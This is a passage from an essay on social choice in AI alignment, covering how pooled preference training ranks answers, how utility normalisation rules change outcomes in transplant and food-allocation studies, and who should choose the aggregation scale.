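*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains how pooled training ranks answers when people disagree. Suppose a developer has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the model must correctly predict the share of comparisons each answer wins. If the prediction for an answer were too low, raising its score would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the scores rank the answers by the share of comparisons they actually win.

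An answer's win rate here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen comparison answer. This is its Borda score, equivalent to its points in a Borda count. Answers that most people find acceptable tend to score higher than answers that some love and others hate. The score also depends on which answers the developer compares.

Ana and Ben show how much this can matter. If they always pick the option they prefer and a tie counts as half a win, b and c each win 58% of their comparisons with the other three options. If a developer then adds a reworded copy of d, c wins three quarters of its comparisons with the copy, because Ben prefers c and Ana is indifferent between the two, while b wins half. This raises c's overall win rate to 62.5% and lowers b's to 56%. If the developer adds a reworded copy of a instead, the two figures swap and b comes out ahead.

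Language models make this a practical problem because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so answers with many close neighbours count for less. Small changes in wording then have little effect. But someone has to choose the measure of distance, which determines when two answers count as nearly the same. The same question arose with variance normalisation, about options that differ only slightly.

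Actual training departs from this ideal. Many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. An answer's rank then depends on how many pairwise majority votes it wins, and a preference shared by 51% of annotators counts as much as one shared by 99%. Reward models also can't set each answer's score independently, because they calculate all scores from the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that such a model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers it. The Pareto condition, which every formula for Ana and Ben satisfied, is therefore not guaranteed.

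### What win rates leave out

Suppose a third of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 3.23 units, and the rest prefer B by 1 unit. The first group picks A 96% of the time and the second group 27% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. A would also win half if everyone were indifferent, but its average utility is about 0.4 units higher than B's in the divided population and equal to B's in the indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues explain that cases like this arise whenever choice probabilities are not a linear function of utility gaps. No method that uses only win rates is guaranteed to find the answer with the highest total utility.

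Asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can reveal much more about how preferences vary, under some conditions on the population. The time people take to answer may also help show how strongly they feel. Both are useful, but if a model assumes equal noise, its utility estimates will still be in units of noise, however much data is used.

Some researchers therefore measure how bad the result could be. Their measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the win rates. The bounds in the survey depend on a number η, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. With at least three answers and a large η, the distortion of pooled training is at least about η and grows no faster than η². If each annotator makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much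 below η/2. An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, roughly achieves this figure by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote.

All these bounds assume that every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Without this cap, losses in the example with 30% of users and a growing M could increase without limit. The cap is weaker than range normalisation, because it lets one person's utilities run from 0 to 1 and another's only from 0.4 to 0.5. But it limits how much any one person can have at stake, and the comparisons can't establish such a limit. The bounds also use the same η for everyone, which again assumes equal noise. A guarantee about lost welfare therefore depends on a prior decision about how to compare people.

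### Following a randomly drawn annotator

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give another description of pooled training. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that the training questions have the same mix as the questions the system will face later. Each person's expected welfare under pooled training is then the same as under a lottery that draws an annotator at random for each question and chooses as that annotator would.

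If annotators always pick their favourite and each is equally likely to be drawn for any question, this lottery is a random dictatorship, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. When choices are noisy, annotators can gain influence by exaggerating. For example, an annotator who honestly picks a favourite 73% of the time moves the lottery 23 percentage points away from a coin toss when drawn, but could move it 50 points by picking the favourite every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that overstating a preference always helps the annotator who does it, and that overstating it further always helps more.

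They then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant in four sets of real choices. The last column below shows how much total utility a random dictatorship would lose compared with the best possible decisions.

| Data | People and choices | How people mostly differ | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | About 400 choices each between two patients, described by 5 features | Size of weights | 15.7% |
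| Food distribution | 19 stakeholders in a food charity, 45 choices each, 7 features | Size of weights | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | Choices between groups drawn from 20 types of character | Direction of weights | 41.8% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each, 15 features | Direction of weights | 26.0% |

In the worst case, a random dictatorship could lose almost everything, because a large majority with weak preferences could outvote a few people with very strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that their data do not have this structure, which is reassuring, but "weak" and "strong" refer to the size of the fitted weights. The losses in the table are also shares of the sum of these fitted utilities, so steady choosers also influence the total against which losses are measured.

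In the kidney and food data, people largely agree on which features should count in a recipient's favour but differ in how much. The scale still matters because they can disagree about trade-offs, such as how many extra years of life justify passing over someone who has waited longer. On an average question about kidneys, about 83% of respondents would be on one side and 17% on the other, and the size of their weights then affects which side prevails. If one respondent's weights were all exactly twice another's, rescaling would change nothing between them, because the two would rank every pair of patients alike.

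### What the size of a weight measures

A respondent's weight can be large for reasons other than strong feeling. If a respondent always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, no answer contradicts that rule, so the unrestricted Bradley–Terry model fits better and better as the weight on years gained grows towards infinity. Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the weight finite by adding a penalty for large weights, as statisticians commonly do. For this respondent, the weight then mainly reflects the penalty and the number of questions answered. A respondent who considers several factors and hesitates over close cases may care just as much but get smaller weights.

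In the kidney data, 23% of comparisons repeated a question that the respondent had already seen, and people changed their answers on 6.9% of these, so no model of an individual could predict more than 93.1% of the repeated choices. The model with simple weighted sums predicted 89.9%, and one that also let the same change in a feature count for more at some points on its scale than at others predicted 92.5%. Most of the gap between the simpler model and the 93.1% limit was therefore a pattern in people's preferences that the model had treated as noise. Missing features could have the same effect, because if someone cares about something that the researchers didn't record, their choices will look erratic and their fitted weights will shrink.

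Even a perfect measure of conviction would not show how much someone has at stake. The kidney respondents were judging which of two other people should receive a transplant. Adding up their utilities gives more say to those with firmer opinions, but the usual argument for adding utilities is that some people gain or lose more than others. It is hard to see why a firm opinion should count for more than a hesitant one here. Equalising the size of the weights seems easier to defend in this case, although there is more than one way to do it.

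### Two ways to equalise weights

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, needed a single set of priorities for allocating donor hearts. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the overall results of possible allocation policies. Each result had six parts:

- average years of life gained per donor
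- survival on the waiting list
- the share of patients on the list who get a transplant
- the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart has to travel

After about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm estimated how much weight each participant put on each objective. The estimates correctly predicted 76% of the participants' answers to further questions. Life years had the highest average weight, at 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list, at 0.28.

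Before averaging, Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each person's six weights so that the squares add up to 1. They note that averaging requires a common normalisation and that they could instead have made the weights themselves add up to 1.

The two versions correspond to familiar rules. Each objective runs from 0 to 1 and no weight is negative, so the sum of a person's weights is the difference in utility between the worst result on every objective and the best. Making the sum equal to 1 is therefore range normalisation over all conceivable results. If the objectives vary independently and equally widely, the standard deviation of a person's utility is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weights, so equalising the lengths is variance normalisation.

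The rules can disagree in a case with two objectives, life years and fairness. Lena cares only about life years, and Marco gives both objectives equal weight. Policy P scores 0.60 on life years and 0.33 on fairness, and policy Q scores 0.50 and 0.60.

| | Weights add up to 1 | Squares add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's weights (life years, fairness) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Marco's weights (life years, fairness) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.71 |
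| Total for P | **1.065** | 1.258 |
| Total for Q | 1.050 | **1.278** |

Lena prefers P and Marco prefers Q. Equalising Euclidean lengths makes Marco's weights about 41% larger relative to Lena's, which is enough to change the winner. This rule generally favours people who care about many objectives over people who care about one. With six objectives, someone who values them all equally would have weights almost two and a half times as large as under the other rule, while the weights of someone with a single concern would stay the same. The choice of rule matters less when participants spread their weights in similar ways.

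Zilberstein and colleagues used the averaged weights to design a new allocation policy. In simulations with historical data, it achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Both percentages depend on the averaged weights and so on the normalisation. But the new policy also did better than the current one on each of the six objectives except travel distance, so most of the case for it doesn't depend on how the researchers weighed one participant against another.

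The result also depends on where each objective's scale starts and ends. Suppose the researchers had doubled the range of the life-years scale, so that P and Q scored 0.30 and 0.25 on it, and had made everyone's weights add up to 1. Lena's utility comes entirely from life years, so each year would count for half as much in her total. In Marco's total, each year would lose only a third of its value, because some of his weight would shift from fairness to life years. Policy Q would then win under this rule too.

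## Who should choose the scale for an AI system

Suppose a developer builds an AI system that must choose between b and c, and lets Ana and Ben vote on how it should scale their utilities. Ana votes for range normalisation because it selects b, and Ben votes for variance normalisation because it selects c, so they are still disagreeing about which option to choose.

Adding up utilities doesn't help to choose a normalisation method, because each method comes out best when judged in its own unit, as it did behind the veil of ignorance. Giving more votes to whoever has more at stake also requires a common unit, to compare Ana's stake with Ben's. The regress ends only if we can justify some procedure without comparing utilities.

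### One person, one vote

Equal voting is the obvious way to choose the scale. The usual defence is that when people disagree about a rule that will bind all of them, nobody's judgment has authority over anyone else's, so each person gets one vote. This argument would hold even if we could prove that one person feels everything twice as strongly as another.

When only two options are available, every normalisation formula reduces to a majority vote, so a critic could call equal voting a scale in disguise. But the justification is different, because range normalisation treats Ana's gain as equal to Ben's, whereas a vote counts their judgments without comparing their gains. Equal voting is also easier to defend for choosing a method than for choosing a bus timetable. If residents vote on the timetable, 99 of them can override a dialysis patient's need without considering it. Voting on the method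 lets them support one that gives need more weight, although they may not do so.

Equal voting therefore ends the regress of justification, but some practical choices remain. With three or more methods on the ballot, the voting rule matters. Suppose 100 people rank three formulas as follows:

- 40 people: range, then mean absolute difference, then variance
- 35 people: variance, then mean absolute difference, then range
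- 25 people: mean absolute difference, then variance, then range

The winning formula depends on the voting rule. Range normalisation wins if people vote only for their favourite. Variance normalisation wins a runoff between the two leading formulas by 60 votes to 40. Mean absolute difference beats each of the others head to head. If Ana and Ben are the only voters, their vote is a tie. Someone must also write the ballot and decide who may vote, and an electorate can't vote on its own membership until somebody has drawn up a first list.

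### Legitimacy and fair procedures

A decision can be legitimate without being right. Ana might think the wrong formula won and still accept that the result binds her. The philosopher Iason Gabriel applies a similar idea to AI. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), he argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, using a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, and that aligning AI does not require finding the true moral theory.

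Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop this view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), where they argue that an AI system's principles must be justifiable to the people it affects, who hold different values. They say it is not enough for the system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide how to combine conflicting judgments.

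None of these positions settles which formula to use for Ana and Ben. Range normalisation favours Ana and variance normalisation favours Ben, and whether either advantage is arbitrary depends on the reasons for it. Social choice theory can identify each formula's properties, but people disagree about which properties matter. The fair-process view is more useful for ruling out procedures. Under that view, for example, Ben could not pick the formula after seeing the options, even if a fair process might have chosen the same one.

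### Developers and experts

At present, developers decide. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to its public document on how its models should behave, and a group from across the company approves the final version. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its model, Claude. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed that document, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

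These documents mainly state principles in words. The training method usually sets the scale, and Halpern and colleagues point out that it fixes trade-offs between values while hiding how it does so. In practice, whoever designs the training therefore makes the choice, even if nobody assigned it to them. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices and what they optimise a model for, but it doesn't tell them how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Frazier (2026) writes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that the US public has little or no oversight of the character of the models its government adopts.

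The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they are responsible for what their systems do. They also know what training can achieve and can correct a bad choice quickly, and a system needs some default before anyone else can comment on it. The main objection is that being responsible for a product does not give them authority over the people it affects. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, argues that under Claude's constitution "Anthropic decides", and that such a comprehensive document closes off questions the public should debate. When Anthropic reported an experiment with public input in 2023, it acknowledged that developers play an "outsized role" in selecting their systems' values.

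Developers can reply that they publish their principles and that dissatisfied customers can switch to another developer. Microsoft, for instance, published a code in September 2026 that differs from Anthropic's on whether an AI system might have moral status. But a system also affects people who aren't its customers and so can't switch, such as a patient whose hospital uses a model to rank transplant candidates. Developers therefore have a good claim to set a temporary default, but a much weaker claim to keep choosing the scale once others are ready to do so.

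Handing the choice to independent experts would remove the commercial interest and might be popular. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to address guardrails for AI. Experts can tell Ana and Ben that variance normalisation sets the exchange rate k at 1.27, and that Ana could lower it by listing near-copies of c. But their competence to compute a scale doesn't entitle them to decide that Ana should lose.

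A defender of experts could answer that the two tasks overlap because much of the work is eliminating bad methods, and this seems right. Experts can show that scaling each decision separately may leave everyone worse off, or that max minus mean always favours Cara over Ben. This gives them a strong claim to prepare the list of methods, as long as they explain what they left off and why.

### Users and everyone affected

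Paying users have agreed to use the system, suffer much of the harm when it fails, and can stop paying. These are good reasons to let the user decide when a personal assistant's answers affect only the person asking. But such cases need no common scale, because there is nobody else's utility to add. Developers can let each user adjust the system, as OpenAI does with many of its defaults.

Where a scale is necessary, letting paying users choose it means that people without money have no say. Some users will take other people's interests into account, but those people would then depend on the users' goodwill.

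Including everyone affected meets this objection. It also fits Gabriel and Keeling's requirement that the system's principles be justifiable to those it affects. But we may not know who these people are until we know the decision. For example, one bus timetable may affect people who live near the hospital, while another affects those near the school. We could include everyone whom any available option would affect. This works for a city, but for a general-purpose AI model it includes nearly everyone alive and many people not yet born.

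With a list this long, we may want to give more say to those the system affects most, which would again require comparing what different people have at stake. We can avoid the comparison by giving everyone an equal say, or make a rough one that few people would dispute, for example by giving an extra vote to anyone whose life depends on the decision. Somebody would need the authority to adopt even a rough comparison.

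### Assemblies, regulators and legislatures

Since nobody can assemble everyone affected, some writers propose choosing a group by lot. Frazier suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from proposals by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The government would then require models under its contracts to follow one of the three. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity and independent of both AI companies and national governments. The proposal concerns the speed of AI development, but a similar assembly could choose a scale.

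A randomly drawn assembly gives everyone the same chance of selection, and its members have time to learn about the problem. But most people never authorised the assembly to act for them. A small assembly can also misrepresent the population by chance. If 55% of the public prefers one formula, there is about an 18% chance that it fails to win a majority among 100 people drawn at random. Supporters can reasonably answer that an assembly should report what people think after studying a question, which may differ from what a poll would find. But this gives more influence to whoever provides the briefing. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and council members would select constitutions but not draft them.

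Legislatures have the authority that assemblies lack. Voters elect legislators to make binding decisions about who gains and who loses, and can later vote them out. Legislatures can also delegate the details to a regulator. The American system for allocating kidneys is a precedent. Data & Society's *Databite No. 140* recounts that a new algorithm took effect in December 2014 after more than ten years of debate, in a transparent and participatory process that addressed the ethical questions openly and included simulations and audits.

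Ten years is a long time in AI development, and a national legislature has no mandate to decide for people abroad. Many people also distrust governments. The legislature could reduce some of these problems by leaving the formula to others and regulating how they choose it. It could specify whom developers must count, require them to publish the scale, and give people a right to challenge the result. These rules would not need rewriting for every new model, but they would still apply only within one country.

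### The AI system itself

An AI system could study far more preferences than any committee, apply a formula consistently and do the work at little cost. AI systems already have some part in deciding what they value. Askell and colleagues list "several Claude models" as co-authors of Claude's constitution, and Anthropic says Claude uses the document to rank possible responses for its own training data.

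OpenAI objects that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. A more intelligent system can find better proofs because mathematics has a standard of correctness, but people disagree about the standards for being "helpful and safe". Letting the system choose the scale may also be circular, because it learns how to weigh Ana against Ben partly from human judgments that some method has already weighted. The system may therefore reproduce its annotators' scale and make their influence harder to see.

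The objection is weaker for people who believe there are facts about how utilities compare. If Ben's pleasures really are twice as intense as Ana's, a very capable system might discover this when people could not. It could correct our estimates, but using them to make decisions would still be a value judgment. And if the system has interests that count, as Anthropic thinks possible, it would be choosing the scale used to weigh its own interests against those of others.

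These problems are less serious if the system only advises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests that Anthropic should always consult the latest Claude model about changes to the constitution and announce when it overrides the model's view. This would give the model a voice but leave the decision with people who can be held responsible.

### Three experiments with public input

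Researchers and developers have already tried involving other people in these choices. The best-known attempts are the food-donation project in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (described by Huang and colleagues), and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

| | WeBuildAI | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
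|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave opinions | 23 participants from four stakeholder groups | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they gave | Choices between recipients of food, and weights for the four groups | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | Rankings of four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, with reasons |
| Who chose the aggregation rule | Researchers | Researchers | OpenAI |
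| Who had the last word | A human dispatcher | Researchers | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

WeBuildAI went furthest in letting participants set the scale. Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. They modelled each participant's judgments about which organisation should receive a donation. For every new donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

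Nearly all participants rejected equal votes. On average, they assigned 46% of the influence to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since there were three staff models and eight from recipient organisations, each staff member had about five times as much influence as each recipient organisation. Self-interest doesn't explain these weights well, because even the donors gave donors the least or tied them for least. Participants mostly cited the staff's knowledge of the operation as their reason, though the decision also concerned who should get food.

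The people who ate the donated food had no vote because, Lee and colleagues explain, these clients usually know little about how donations reach them and the charity did not have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them. This was practical for a first trial, but it excluded the people with perhaps the most at stake. The researchers planned to include them later.

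The researchers chose the Borda count because it is simple and handles errors in the estimated preferences well. They asked participants about it, and most of the reported reactions were favourable, but three participants found it hard to think of an alternative. Lee and colleagues then tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread food more evenly than the staff had, reducing the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) from 0.68 to 0.42. It also sent more food to poorer areas and shortened the median journey from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. These results are good, but they don't show whether 46% was the right weight for the staff.

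In Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. After moderators had removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and gave each statement the score

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

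The highest-scoring statements went into the constitution until it contained 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The effective cut-off was a score of 0.723.

Multiplying the shares gives the two groups equal influence despite their different sizes. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one scores 0.665 and fails. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74 and passes, although both have about 86% support overall. When the level of support is the same in both groups, one vote in the smaller group affects the score nearly twice as much as one in the larger group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which overlooks this protection for the smaller group. The description is accurate, however, for minorities that the software didn't separate into their own group.

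Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choices like these gave them "researcher degrees of freedom". They also left the model to make trade-offs between conflicting principles. A thousand people helped decide which principles to include, but they did not decide how much one principle should outweigh another, which a common scale would settle.

OpenAI's participants ranked answers instead of writing principles. The company compared their rankings with those of a model applying its existing Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. It then turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it acknowledges that such an automated process may not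 provide enough legitimacy.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the participants shared, just as Huang and colleagues selected statements that both groups supported. Starting there is sensible because shared preferences give the strongest grounds for a change. But where everyone agrees, every scale leads to the same result, so these two experiments provide little evidence about how the public would choose between Ana and Ben.

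Some newer projects come closer. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee helped set weights for different kinds of impact, and an algorithm combined these weights with individual votes to divide a shared budget. Others widen participation without transferring control. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combines models from many contributors, but its researchers assembled and operated the systems centrally, and state that they did not implement collective governance.

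### Fixing the rule in advance

If Ana and Ben had chosen a formula before seeing the options, neither could have picked one just to get b or c. Choosing in advance can also remove people's reason to misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is true of a random dictatorship if its designer sets in advance each person's chance of being drawn, and those chances don't depend on the reports.

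People can still manipulate the weights when the normalisation formula is fixed in advance. Variance normalisation calculates Ana's weight from the preferences she reports, so she can raise it by feigning indifference about a and d. People may also know in advance which formula suits them. Lena, who cares only about life years, could expect to do better under range normalisation than variance normalisation. Choosing the formula in advance reduces self-serving votes but does not eliminate them, and it works best when the formula will cover many unpredictable decisions.

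WeBuildAI shows that people don't always use what they know to their own advantage. Its participants discussed how much voting power each group should have after seeing the average model for each group, so they could have favoured groups that agreed with them. Donors gave themselves a low weight, which suggests that at least some did not. But the donors had little at stake, and people may behave differently when more depends on the result.

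### Publishing several scales

A developer could report which option each plausible scale would have selected. For Ana and Ben, it could publish the threshold of 10/9 for k. Ana would then know which judgment kept her from getting b. If every plausible scale selects the same option, there is no need to dispute the formula.

Whoever decides which scales are plausible can still mislead everyone else, for instance by omitting every scale that selects c. Publishing the raw preference data, with names removed, would let others test the scales that the developer left out. OpenAI released data from its study, as did Huang and colleagues. In a small group, though, people might still recognise Ana from her preferences.

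Openness can also reduce trust. 412 Food Rescue's software shows how each stakeholder group ranked a recommended organisation. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair. If her loss of trust was justified, it was a benefit of openness.

Some guarantees hold whichever scale is chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a rule that maximises total utility on condition that nobody does worse, on average over many decisions, than if the system chose at random. Checking this condition only requires comparing each person's result with what that person would get from random choice, so changing anyone's unit doesn't affect whether it is met. In their data on chatbot answers, both pooled training and maximising total utility without the condition left some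 annotators worse off than random choice would have. Adding the condition prevents this but lowers average utility.

If the choice between b and c is the only decision, the guarantee requires a coin toss, because raising the chance of b above one half harms Ben and raising the chance of c above one half harms Ana. Over many decisions, Ana can lose some and still come out ahead. The developer must then use a scale to choose between the policies that meet the guarantee, but a bad choice of scale can do less damage.

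### Reasons and appeals

Giving reasons forces whoever chose the scale to defend it to the person who lost. Ana would not accept "We wanted Ben to have c", but she might accept "We gave each of you the same expected influence over a broad range of decisions". Even if she didn't, she could check the claim and dispute the definition of influence. She could also hold the developer to the same reason next time, when it might favour her. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing behavioural rules, which is that any change then has to be explicit.

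Preference data provide little material for such an exchange. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a ranking records what someone prefers but not why, so a reasoned disagreement about free speech looks the same as a difference in taste. OpenAI's study partly avoided this problem by asking participants to explain their rankings. The explanations helped researchers propose changes but did not determine how much weight anyone's ranking should get.

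An appeal would help the dialysis patient if the developer had treated the bus as a minor convenience for everyone. It could also correct factual mistakes, such as counting three versions of c as three separate options. But if people could appeal just because they disliked their weight, Ana and Ben would both appeal every decision, and the scale would again depend on who argued best. Appeals therefore need limited grounds, which could reasonably include a missing stakeholder, a missing option, an error in applying the formula, and a severe harm that the formula missed.

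Whoever hears the appeal would have to be independent of the original decision and have the power to change the result. Neither condition is assured at present. In WeBuildAI, the dispatcher who could override the algorithm belonged to the group that already had the most votes. Lawfare notes that Claude's constitution seems to invite public review, but that it is not yet clear whether reviewers will have any real authority to amend it.
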